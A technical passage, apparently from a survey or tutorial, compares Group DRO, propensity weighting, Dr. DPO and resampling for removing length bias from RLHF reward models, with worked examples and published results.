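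A reward model can memorise a small group, so a low training loss on that group is weak evidence that the model will do well on new pairs. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. With C at 2, a group of 900 aligned pairs gets an extra 0.07 and a group of 100 conflicting pairs gets 0.20. These terms do not depend on the reward model, so they have no gradient and affect training only through the group weights, which settle when the training loss is 0.13 lower on the conflicting pairs than on the aligned ones.

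In the bird task, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Doubling C from its best value of 2 favoured the small groups too much and hurt the large ones.

The adjustment can also magnify the variance problem described in the previous section. If the two conflicting pairs with very large length gaps formed their own group, a C of 2 would add 1.41 to their loss. Those two pairs could then receive most of the training weight.

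Jo, Kim and Chae also object, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), that group DRO allows for changes in how common each group is but assumes that the training examples represent their group well. For example, if a few dozen conflicting pairs come mostly from coding prompts, a low loss on them does not guarantee a low loss on conflicting pairs from chat. Their extension also protects against shifts within each group, and allows for larger shifts in smaller groups.

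### Equal losses and independence from length

Group DRO minimizes the highest group loss. This sometimes makes the label independent of length, although that is not its aim. If a reward model can detect only which response is longer, scoring the longer one higher reduces the loss on aligned pairs and raises it on conflicting pairs, so the higher of the two losses is lowest when both responses get equal scores. Inverse-propensity weighting gives the same result.

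The two methods can disagree once the reward model also detects quality. For any fixed pair of group weights, the weight-ratio identity implies that a flexible reward model subtracts a constant from the longer response's lead. Group DRO chooses the constant that makes the two average losses equal. In the three earlier examples, where q stands for quality and z for length, the best score differences are:

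| | Raters like length | Better answers are longer | Quality and length are independent given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 2q + z | 2q | 2q + 0.41z |
| Inverse-propensity weights | 2q + 0.55z | 2q − 0.99z | 2q |
| Group DRO | 2q + 0.69z | 2q − 1.15z | 2q |

When raters like length, Group DRO removes less of the length bonus than inverse-propensity weighting does. It stops shifting weight away from the aligned pairs once the group losses are equal. They become equal at 0.39, when the aligned pairs still have 54% of the total weight.

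Group DRO over-corrects more when better answers tend to be longer and raters ignore length. A reward model that judges exactly as the raters do has an average loss of 0.19 on aligned pairs and 0.83 on conflicting ones, because the raters chose the worse response in only 3% of the aligned pairs but 35% of the conflicting ones. Group DRO adds weight to the conflicting pairs until the model learns a length penalty that brings both losses to about 0.45.

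The methods can differ more when matched pairs form a third group. Suppose the losses are 0.65 on matched pairs, 0.60 on conflicting pairs and 0.20 on aligned pairs. Group DRO would keep adding weight to the matched pairs, even though their loss may be high only because they are hard to judge. Closing the gap between conflicting and aligned pairs would not improve its objective, so a length bias could remain.

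Sagawa and colleagues also compare Group DRO with fixed weights in general. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the Group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss for some set of fixed weights, but finding those weights requires solving the robust problem first. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, suitable weights may not exist. In their two-example illustration, the robust solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while minimising the weighted loss gives a worst loss of 1.0 for any fixed weights.

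### When the worst group is full of wrong labels

A group can have a high loss because training has neglected it or because its labels are wrong. Group DRO treats both cases the same way. Suppose 900 aligned pairs all have correct labels, but half of 100 conflicting pairs have wrong ones. The table shows how much higher the better response scores after training, first for a reward model that detects only quality and then for one that also detects length.

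| Training | Better response's lead, quality only | Better response's lead when it is longer, quality and length |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Inverse-propensity weights | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Group DRO | 0 | 0.48 |

With quality as its only input, the reward model cannot get the conflicting group's loss below 0.693, which it reaches by giving both responses in every pair the same score. Scoring the better response higher raises that loss. Group DRO therefore produces a reward model that has learned nothing, even though 950 of the 1,000 labels are correct. Inverse-propensity weighting is also harmed, but the weight of a conflicting pair never exceeds 5, however high the loss is.

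A reward model that detects length can also reduce the loss by penalizing length. The rater chose the shorter response in every conflicting pair, so the penalty helps on all of them, including those with wrong labels. The model thus learns a length penalty from the labelling errors, and it scores a better but longer response only 0.48 points above the other one.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, describe the same weakness in a robust objective that does not use groups. Its weights grow exponentially with the loss of each example, so a few mislabelled examples can dominate training. To counter this, they multiply each loss by a classifier's estimate of how closely the responses resemble ones that people preferred. Averaging within groups, as Group DRO does, reduces the effect of a single bad label but does not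 help when errors are common throughout a group.

One possible fix is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss any model could reach on it. In the quality-only example, that means subtracting 0.693 for the conflicting pairs and nothing for the aligned ones, which restores the better response's lead to 1.39 points. The developer would have to estimate these minimum losses, for instance by having several people rate the same pairs and measuring how often they disagree.

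### Results on images and text

Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on three classification tasks in 2019. In Waterbirds, only 56 of 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In CelebA, where the task was to classify celebrities' hair colour, 1,387 of 162,770 images showed blond men. In MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, words such as "never" often appear in contradictions.

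| Task | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 11 to 41 points, while average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. These gains depended on regularisation that kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. On the two image tasks, sampling all groups with equal frequency came close to Group DRO.

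Delzer and Bender (2026) used much less data in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They tested nine combinations of dataset and correlation pattern, eight of which had 800 training images, with only 8 in each minority group. They applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the misleading feature, rather than using it to train networks from scratch.

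With correct group labels, Group DRO raised the average of the group accuracies in all nine settings and the accuracy of the worst group in eight. For tissue images whose colour revealed the hospital of origin, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.2% to 53.9% in one setting and from 42.1% to 75.6% in another. For hair colour, with gender as the misleading feature, it rose by only 1 to 2 points. In the ninth setting, smiling faces with a watermark, it fell from 7.3% to 4.8%.

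Several newer methods did better overall than group DRO. The most consistent one generates altered images and adds to the training data those that expose the network's mistakes. It had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings. Group DRO also often needed several hundred passes through the data, and sometimes more than a thousand.

Delzer and Bender warn that their validation sets had only two images from each minority group, which made the choice of settings and stopping point unreliable. A developer with few conflicting pairs would have the same problem, so some of those pairs are worth reserving for validation. Errors in the group labels also reduced the benefit in some settings. When a clustering method supplied the labels for the second tissue setting, worst-group accuracy fell to 38.6%, below the starting point. Labels based on a language model's tone scores are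 open to this kind of error, unlike labels based on exact word counts.

### Group-robust training on preference data

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same objective to language models trained directly on preferences. The method minimises the worst group's loss, using either DPO or the related identity preference optimisation (IPO). Its groups are kinds of people or tasks, such as residents of different countries, rather than pairs with different surface features. The paper abbreviates the method as GRPO, which more often refers to group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.

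The first experiments simulated two groups with different preferences, using 300 comparisons and repeating each experiment 20 times. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size achieved much of the robust objective's benefit. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, those weights were all the same and had no effect, while the robust objective still reduced the worst group's loss.

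The experiment with real data used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question, the most popular answer in a country was the chosen response and a random alternative was the rejected one. Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on these pairs. Over five runs, the robust version of IPO had a lower worst-country loss and a higher worst-country accuracy than ordinary IPO. It shifted weight to the two countries on which the model had been least accurate before preference training. Ramesh and colleagues note that the method has no significant advantage when the groups are balanced and equally difficult.

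Ramesh and colleagues add the group's identity to the prompt so that the model can give different answers for different countries. This would fail for length groups because the identity would reveal the label. If the group is "the rater chose the longer response", the reward model could identify the winner from word counts alone. A developer would have to use the group only for weighting and hide it from the reward model.

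A later application of group-robust training found no benefit over ordinary DPO. Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FinRegQA-EU*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 359 preference pairs about European financial regulation. Language models graded its answers to 100 new questions on a scale from 1 to 5. DPO averaged 2.085 and group-robust training 2.056, compared with 1.959 before training. The main text does not specify the groups, and an average would not show a gain confined to the worst one. The group-robust model wrote shorter answers, at 200 words compared with 237 for DPO, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

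Neither study reports results for groups based on length or formatting. The calculations above and the image results are therefore better, though still indirect, evidence of how Group DRO might handle those features.

#### Dr. DPO moves weight in the opposite direction

Some robust methods for preference data need no groups. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* is one example: this 2025 paper protects against a range of possible shifts in people's preferences. Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, aims at wrong labels. Its loss is

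−β′ × log(average of exp(h / β′))

where h is the log of the probability that the model gives to the observed label, and β′ controls how unequal the weights are. During training, each pair's weight is proportional to exp(h / β′). In their example, two pairs have h values of −0.1 and −1.0. With β′ at 0.1, the weights are about 2.0 and 0.0, so the pair that the model finds surprising has almost no influence.

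Dr. DPO moves weight towards pairs with a low loss, whereas Group DRO moves it towards groups with a high loss, although Wu and colleagues describe Dr. DPO as optimising for the worst case. Favouring low-loss pairs helps when surprising labels are wrong. Wu and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data after reversing 40% of the labels. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 61.7% of the time with Dr. DPO and 49.0% with DPO. With the original labels, the figures were 56.7% and 54.4%. Zhu and colleagues found a smaller difference on the same data with Mistral-7B, 75.2% compared with 74.8%, which is well within the margin of error.

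This weighting can make bias toward surface features worse. With β′ at its default of 1, a pair's weight is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the observed label. If a reward model relies on length and is 98% confident that the longer response wins, an aligned pair gets a relative weight of 0.98 and a conflicting pair gets 0.02, the reverse of their overlap weights. If length were the only input in the running example of 1,000 pairs, ordinary training would give the longer response a lead of 0.41 points, but the Dr. DPO loss would keep falling as the lead grew beyond that, with no finite optimum. Randomly reversed labels do not test for this problem, because they affect aligned and conflicting pairs alike.

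### Pairs near the boundary between groups

Length differences are continuous, but Group DRO puts each pair in exactly one group. If the matched group ends at a difference of 50 words, a pair with a difference of 49 words and one with a difference of 51 can get quite different weights.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) lets each example belong partly to several groups. An example's memberships add up to 1, and each group's loss is an average over examples, weighted by their membership in that group. The sum of a group's memberships across examples replaces the group size, including in the C/√n adjustment.

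For length, a developer could let membership in the matched group fall steadily from 1 when the two responses are equally long to 0 when they differ by 100 words. A pair whose chosen response is 30 words longer would then be 70% matched and 30% aligned. Suppose that, among 1,000 pairs, the matched group has a total membership of 200 and a group weight of 0.2, while the aligned group has a total membership of 500 and a group weight of 0.3. Relative to an average of 1, a fully matched pair has a weight of 1.0 and a fully aligned pair has 0.6. The pair with the 30-word difference gets 70% of the first weight plus 30% of the second, or 0.88. Partial membership therefore makes a pair's weight change gradually with the length difference instead of jumping at a group boundary.

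Ghosal and Li designed these memberships for uncertainty about a discrete attribute, such as a photograph whose background shows both land and water. Their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 90.7% and 88.7% for ordinary Group DRO. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, but the method needed group labels only for the validation images. A word count gives the length difference exactly, so the benefit for preference pairs would come from smoother weights, which these experiments did not test.

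## Weighting compared with resampling

Propensity weights, overlap weights and Group DRO all multiply a pair's loss by a number. Resampling instead changes how often each pair appears in training. Undersampling deletes randomly chosen aligned pairs until the aligned and conflicting groups are the same size, while oversampling adds copies of the conflicting pairs. Weighted sampling with replacement leaves the dataset unchanged and draws each training example with probability proportional to its weight, so one pair may be drawn several times and another not at all.

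Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs are aligned and 100 are conflicting. Undersampling keeps all the conflicting pairs and 100 of the aligned ones. Oversampling includes each conflicting pair nine times, which makes 1,800 training examples in total. Weighted sampling draws a conflicting pair half the time.

Papers use "reweighting" to mean different things. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses it for weighted sampling, while *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) uses it for multiplying the loss by a weight.

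### The same average gradient from different batches

Let gᵢ be the gradient of pair i and wᵢ its weight. Loss weighting picks each of the n pairs with probability 1/n and multiplies its gradient by wᵢ. Weighted sampling picks pair i with probability wᵢ / Σw and leaves its gradient unchanged. The average gradients are

loss weighting: Σ (1/n) × wᵢ × gᵢ

weighted sampling: Σ (wᵢ / Σw) × gᵢ

If the weights average 1, their sum Σw equals the number of pairs n, and weighting and resampling give the same expected loss. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Upsample or Upweight?* that the two methods are equivalent when every training step uses the whole dataset. Switching from one to the other therefore does not prevent over-correction.

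In practice, the two methods differ because each training step uses a small batch. With 900 aligned and 100 conflicting pairs, the loss weights are 0.56 and 5. A random batch of 8 contains no conflicting pair 43% of the time, so with loss weighting many steps train the model only on aligned pairs. Weighted sampling puts an average of four conflicting pairs in a batch of 8 and leaves them out only 0.4% of the time. In a batch of 64, the total weight of the conflicting pairs averages 32 with either method, but its standard deviation is 12 with loss weighting and 4 with weighted sampling. Small batches are realistic for reward models. Singhal and colleagues, for example, used a batch size of 2 with two steps of gradient accumulation.

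If aligned and conflicting pairs have gradients of similar size, the average squared gradient is E[w²] times as large under loss weighting as under resampling, or 2.8 times in this example. A weighted batch of 64 is then about as noisy as a resampled batch of 23. Loss weighting would be less noisy only if the squared gradients of aligned pairs were more than nine times as large as those of conflicting pairs. Conflicting pairs are more likely to have the larger gradients, because a reward model that has learned the length pattern makes larger errors on them.

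When surface patterns are milder, like the length imbalances in Singhal's three datasets, batch noise is almost the same for weighting and resampling. It is therefore a reason to prefer resampling only where surface features strongly predict the label.

### How much of the data each method uses

With a share p of aligned pairs, undersampling keeps 2(1 − p) of the data. Loss weighting keeps every pair, and its effective sample size is 4p(1 − p) of the data. For 1,000 pairs:

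| Share of aligned pairs | Pairs left after undersampling | Effective sample size with loss weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 800 | 960 |
| 90% | 200 | 360 |
| 99% | 20 | 40 |

Loss weighting is more precise than undersampling by a factor of 2p, where p is the share of aligned pairs, so the factor never exceeds 2. When conflicting pairs are scarce, their number limits the precision of both methods, so using 900 aligned pairs instead of 100 improves precision only by a factor of 1.8. Undersampling reduces training compute. At p = 0.9, an epoch takes 200 examples instead of 1,000.

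Oversampling has the same effective sample size as loss weighting, 360, but its epoch is 1.8 times as long as one pass through the original data. Weighted sampling approaches 360 only after many draws. In one epoch of 1,000 draws, it picks each conflicting pair about five times but misses 516 of the 900 aligned pairs. Random variation in how often each pair is drawn reduces the effective sample size to about 265. Three epochs of draws would raise it to about 321. For a reward model that trains for a single epoch, loss weighting therefore makes fuller use of the data, though its steps are noisier.

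The ranking can change when some pairs have extreme propensities. In the earlier dataset with two strata, undersampling within each stratum keeps 720 of the 900 pairs with moderate length gaps and 4 of the 100 pairs with very large ones. The resulting 724 pairs compare with an effective sample size of 452 for full inverse-propensity weights and 872 for overlap weights. Like overlap weights, undersampling reduces the influence of the aligned pairs in a lopsided stratum, so no conflicting pair counts more than once.

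### The stability argument for resampling

An and colleagues argue that loss weighting can add noise to training and may also lead it to the wrong solution. They start from two groups whose shares in the data differ from the shares they should have. Weighting and resampling both correct the average gradient, but the gradient has a higher variance under weighting. They also assume that each group has its own minimum of the loss and that training uses plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters by a fixed learning rate times the gradient.

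The simplest example in "Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients" has one parameter. Group A's loss has its minimum at −1 and is flat for all positive values, while group B's has its minimum at +1 and is flat for all negative values. Group B should make up 60% of the data but makes up only 10%, so its examples get a weight of 6 and group A's get 0.44. The combined loss is lowest at +1.

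Near +1, only examples from group B move the parameter. Each one multiplies the parameter's distance from the minimum by 1 − (learning rate × weight). If the learning rate times the weight exceeds 2, the step overshoots so far that the parameter ends up farther away than it started. The paper's stability conditions reduce to this rule:

learning rate ≤ 2 / weight

The limit is 0.33 for group B and 4.5 for group A. With resampling, every example has a weight of 1 and the limit is 2 at both minima. An and colleagues simulated training with a learning rate of 0.5. The weighted run started at 1.1, close to the best solution, and soon moved to −1. The resampled run started at 2.0 and settled near +1. Six ordinary steps on the same preference pair recompute the reward model's error each time, while one step with a weight of 6 uses only the initial error.

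An and colleagues give a second argument for learning rates low enough to satisfy the stability condition. They approximate SGD by a continuous random process and use piecewise linear losses. With the same group shares, weighting makes the noise variance about 180 times as large around +1 as around −1. Over a long run, the process therefore spends more time near −1, the wrong minimum. Resampling makes the noise equal at both minima, so the process spends more time near the one with the lower loss.

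This second example probably exaggerates the danger. Under the paper's condition, weighting would favour the wrong minimum even if the data were split 50:50 and the target were 40:60, which requires weights of only 0.8 and 1.2.

Reward models usually train for about one epoch with Adam or a similar adaptive optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Several of the premises then fail or become doubtful:

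- The average gradients are still equal, and loss weighting still has the higher variance when conflicting pairs are rare.
- Separate minima for the two groups are doubtful. Aligned and conflicting pairs act on the same parameters at the same time, pulling the effect of length in opposite directions. If the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the loss is convex and has no second minimum to fall into. A neural network's loss may have many minima, but they need not divide along these lines.
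- Training does not use plain SGD. Adam's rescaling limits the step that a heavily weighted pair can cause, so the rule of 2 divided by the weight does not apply directly.
- One epoch with a declining learning rate ends long before the parameters could reach the long-run distribution in the second argument.

Loss weighting is still predicted to learn more slowly and less steadily than resampling. Gradient clipping, a common training setting that caps the size of each gradient, can also add a bias. It shrinks the gradients from batches with heavily weighted conflicting pairs more than the others, so those pairs count for less than their weights imply. Resampling avoids most of this bias because it gives conflicting pairs no extra weight in the loss.

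An and colleagues found an advantage for resampling in experiments with Adam, although their theory does not cover Adam. They trained a three-layer network for five epochs to predict which bank customers would take out a deposit, with 4,640 positive cases and 36,548 negative ones. The chance that the network ranked a random positive case above a random negative one was 0.952 with oversampling, 0.931 with loss weighting and 0.928 with neither. In a second experiment, on house prices, oversampling for 400 epochs gave an average squared error 12% below the best weighted result. Neither experiment resembles training a large pretrained network for one epoch.

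### Results from translation and classification

The translation experiments in *Upsample or Upweight?* are closer to language-model training. Li and colleagues used Adam to train a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. The size of the gradient varied more between batches with loss weighting (a variance of 2.25) than with sampling (0.62). Sampling reduced the validation loss faster at every strength they tried, but both methods eventually reached the same loss.

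Strong oversampling also caused overfitting. A model trained on Romanian and French together began to memorise the Romanian examples before it had finished learning French. The paper's remedy, Cooldown, heavily oversamples the language with less data at first, then returns to the original proportions. That schedule would work poorly for preference pairs, because the last part of training would bring back the length pattern.

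Idrissi and colleagues made simple balancing a standard baseline for image and text classifiers that rely on misleading features. They compared it with Group DRO on four datasets, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method. The table gives averages over the four datasets, and its second column shows the results with weak regularisation and no early stopping.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Drop with weak regularisation | Minutes per epoch |
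|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 9.4 points | 39 |
| Undersampling the groups | 78.8% | 1.5 points | 5 |
| Weighted sampling of the groups | 78.4% | 12 points | 33 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 10.3 points | 39 |

Undersampling Waterbirds to four groups of 56 images left only 224 of the 4,795 training images, yet worst-group accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.1%. The exception was MultiNLI, where undersampling reached 68.9% and Group DRO 78.0%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that misleading words affect only a small part of MultiNLI, so removing the pattern did not make up for the lost examples. This exception is relevant to reward models because length imbalances in preference data are also mild. The study did not test loss weighting, so it supports balancing in general more than resampling in particular.

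Later work explained some of these results and qualified others. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a type of linear classifier, deleting data to equalise the groups can reduce the worst group's error when the data contain many extreme values. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), LaBonte, Hill and colleagues compared undersampling, weighted sampling and loss weighting, using pretrained networks and an Adam-type optimiser. Weighted sampling and loss weighting behaved similarly. On the two datasets with the most uneven classes, both lost their benefit over long training runs, probably because the networks memorised the rare examples. Stopping early seemed to prevent this.

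This comparison gives less reason to prefer resampling than An's experiments do, and its pretrained networks are more like a reward model. However, LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes without regard to the misleading feature. Undersampling lowered accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, because cutting the land birds to a third removed most of the few that appeared over water. Similarly, deleting aligned pairs at random could remove much of a small but important category, such as safety prompts.

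Their own method first removes part of the larger class and then uses weighted sampling to balance what remains. It beat the other three methods on two of three datasets. With 900 aligned and 100 conflicting pairs, a developer could keep 300 of the aligned pairs and draw each conflicting pair three times as often as an aligned one. This would use 40% of the data and give an effective sample size of 300, close to the 360 from weighting all 1,000 pairs.

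### Length balancing on preference pairs

Singhal and colleagues sorted preference pairs by length difference into bins 10 tokens wide, undersampled them to make the distribution symmetric, and then trained reward models on the remaining pairs. For example, if the chosen response was about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would delete 100 of the 300.

| Dataset | Accuracy of always picking the longer response | Reward-model accuracy, before → after | Reward-length correlation, before → after | Minimum share of pairs deleted |
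|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 | 11% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 | 19% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 | 26% |

The paper does not report how many pairs the procedure deleted, so the last column is calculated from the length imbalance. If the longer response wins a share p of the pairs, balancing the dataset requires deleting at least a share 2p − 1 of them. Balancing within narrow bins of length difference deletes more. If a bin holds 100 pairs and raters ignore length, the longer response's wins and losses will still differ by about 8 on average, and those 8 pairs must be deleted. In a bin of only 4 pairs, the expected loss is 1.5 pairs, or 38%. Very large length gaps are rare, so binning removes a larger share of the pairs that have them.

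Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points, for reasons that are hard to separate. The reward models had fewer pairs to learn from and had lost a shortcut that presumably still worked on the test pairs. On WebGPT, the balanced model did worse than always picking the longer response. The slightly negative correlations on WebGPT and Stack are also consistent with some over-correction. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed test distribution can distinguish a successful correction from an over-correction, so the accuracies cannot show which occurred.

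Singhal and colleagues suspect, but do not establish, that balancing was less effective on RLCD because a small set of easy, length-biased examples still dominates training. Bin width may also have contributed. RLCD responses average 45 tokens, so a 10-token bin spans more than a fifth of an average response, compared with 6% in WebGPT and 4% in Stack. A length pattern could therefore persist within each bin.

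A third explanation is that the RLCD reward model learned to reward content that is more common in longer responses. If the more helpful test responses are usually longer, the scores of a reward model that did not use length would still correlate positively with length. RLCD also had the highest accuracy after balancing, which suggests that its model had learned something other than length.

Another intervention in the same paper did better on accuracy. It added pairs in which a response to the prompt is preferred to a response to a different prompt. These pairs teach relevance and do not target length. The correlations fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, while accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 2.6 points.

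The effect on the final language model also differed between datasets. After reinforcement learning with the balanced Stack reward model, responses averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 with the ordinary reward model, and simulated raters preferred them 57% of the time. With the balanced RLCD model, responses shortened from 94 to 82 tokens but won only 44% of comparisons. The WebGPT entry is blank, which elsewhere in the paper means that the reward did not rise during the run.

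#### A second test on WebGPT

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) repeated the balancing procedure on WebGPT with a different base model, Vicuna-7B. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.51 to −0.11, much as in the earlier experiment, but accuracy fell only from 62.2% to 59.1%. Failures rose from 19% to 44% on the data they call length-sensitive and fell from 64% to 37% on the data they call length-neutral.

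Bu and colleagues introduce these terms to separate prompts that call for a long answer from those that do not, but they assign them by the preference label. A pair is length-sensitive if the chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one, so the two sets are essentially the aligned and the conflicting pairs. The figures therefore show that the reward model stopped following the length pattern, but not that it failed on questions that need a long answer.

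After balancing, the model was wrong more often on aligned pairs than on conflicting ones. This does not necessarily mean that balancing over-corrected. In the earlier example where raters like length, a reward model that judged only quality would rank 78% of aligned pairs and 94% of conflicting pairs correctly, because raters sometimes prefer a worse response for its length.

Balancing lowered accuracy by 3.6 points with Llama-3-8B and 5.7 with Vicuna-13B. When Bu and colleagues tested the Vicuna-7B model on other datasets, balancing lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on Stack but only 0.1 on a set of assistant dialogues. After reinforcement learning with the balanced reward model, responses averaged 125 tokens, compared with 261 with the ordinary reward model and 198 before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o preferred the shorter responses in 25% of comparisons and those from ordinary training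 in 45%. If GPT-4o favors longer responses, that could explain part of the gap, but the shorter responses may also have left out useful content.

#### Partial balancing

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* uses a softer kind of balancing to train small reward models, whose scores then help to select pairs for a larger model. It separates pairs in which the chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one from pairs in which it is shorter. If their shares are f₊ and f₋, the pairs with the longer chosen response make up this share of the training sample:

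exp(f₊ / τ) / [exp(f₊ / τ) + exp(f₋ / τ)]

The temperature τ sets the strength of the correction. With shares of 60% and 40%, a τ of 1 reduces the larger share to 55%, and very high values bring it close to 50%. For these shares, values below about 0.49 make the imbalance worse, and a τ of 0.1 raises the larger share to 88%. A developer should therefore compute the resulting share before training. The method also ignores the size of the length gap, so opposite imbalances at small and large gaps can remain.

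The paper combines this sampling with a length penalty, which it subtracts from the score difference both in the training loss and when using the scores later. A fully flexible reward model would learn to offset the penalty, because the method fits the penalized difference to the labels and then uses that same difference afterwards. The penalty can still matter if training stops early. Removing only the penalty made the selected data less useful, and so did removing both the penalty and the sampling. The effect of the sampling alone remains unknown.

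### Choosing a method for preference pairs

No published study appears to compare loss weighting and resampling directly on preference pairs. The length-balancing experiments compare undersampling against no correction or against changes to the reward model's design. A fair test would use the same target distribution and number of training steps for both methods, and would tune the learning rate separately for each.

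Loss weights handle continuous features without bins, since each pair's weight comes from its own feature difference. Undersampling can also avoid bins if a developer keeps every conflicting pair and keeps each aligned pair with probability (1 − e) / e, where e is the surface propensity of its label. If every 100 extra words add 0.4 to the log-odds of winning, this keeps 67% of aligned pairs with a 100-word gap and 9% of those with a 600-word gap.

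With several features, bins quickly become too small. Ten bins for each of three features make 1,000 cells, which would leave 18 pairs per cell in a dataset the size of WebGPT's training set. Balancing the cells would then mean discarding about a fifth of the data, even if the imbalances arose only by chance. The surface propensity avoids this by combining all the features into one number.

Loss weighting and oversampling suit small datasets because they use every pair. Oversampling carries a greater risk of memorisation, since the model sees a pair with nine copies nine times in each epoch. Undersampling has little downside when the dataset is large or the budget allows training on only part of it, because the developer would have to leave out some pairs anyway.

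None of the methods protects against labelling errors. If raters mislabel 2% of pairs at random and 900 of 1,000 pairs appear aligned, about 18 of the 100 apparently conflicting pairs are mistakes. These mistakes make up 1.8% of the original data but 9% of the balanced data, whether the developer weights, copies or deletes pairs. Undersampling does avoid the extreme weights that full inverse-propensity weighting can give to mislabelled pairs.

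Resampling is usually easier to implement than loss weighting. Undersampling and oversampling produce an ordinary dataset that works with any training program, and the developer can check the balance by counting pairs. Loss weighting requires a custom loss function that matches each weight to its pair and does not rescale the weights within each batch. Weighting is more convenient when the weights change during training, as in Group DRO, because the developer would have to rebuild a resampled dataset after every update.

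## When weights stop mattering in large networks

The weight-ratio identity describes a pair that raters label differently on different occasions, but most preference datasets contain each pair only once, with a single label. A network that can fit every pair separately can keep reducing its loss on a pair by widening the score gap in favour of the recorded winner, whether the pair's weight is 0.5 or 25. One objection to loss weighting is therefore that such a network may end up near the same solution whatever the weights are.

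Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons between the first and second responses, but only one between the first and third. The first should beat the third 73% of the time, but one comparison records only one winner, so the best-fitting reward gap between them is infinite, with a 27% chance that it favors the third response. Multiplying the loss on that comparison by any positive weight leaves the gap infinite.

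### Why the weights drop out of a linear model

The argument is clearest for a linear reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Let xᵢ be the features of the chosen response in pair i minus those of the rejected one, and let θ be the model's coefficients. The chosen response leads by θ·xᵢ. The data are separable if some θ makes this lead positive in every pair. Doubling such a θ doubles every lead and lowers the loss, so no finite θ minimizes the loss, and training makes the coefficients grow without limit.

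The ranking of responses depends only on the direction of θ, not its size. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that with the logistic loss this direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the solution of

maximise over θ of length 1: the smallest θ·xᵢ in the dataset

This formula contains no weights. To see why they drop out, consider a pair with a large lead m and a weight w. The strength of its gradient is about

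w × e⁻ᵐ = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 25 therefore has the same effect as taking log 25, or 3.2 points, off the pair's lead. That matters a lot when leads are around 2 points but very little when they are around 50. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler argument for whole-number weights. A weight of 3 is equivalent to including a pair three times, and copying a pair does not change which pair has the smallest lead.

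For example, suppose the chosen response is one unit better in all 1,000 pairs, and also one unit longer in 900 pairs and one unit shorter in the other 100. Without weights, the length coefficient settles at half of log 9, or 1.10, while the quality coefficient keeps growing. Inverse-propensity weights of 0.56 for the 900 pairs and 5 for the 100 reduce the length coefficient to zero. This reduction is the same however long training lasts, but it equals 22% of the quality coefficient when that is 5 and only 5.5% when it is 20.

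Reaching that second stage takes an extremely long time. With a learning rate of 1, the quality coefficient in this example reaches 5 after about 250 steps but 20 only after about 800 million. Soudry and colleagues prove that, in general, the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. They also note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can lead to a different limit.

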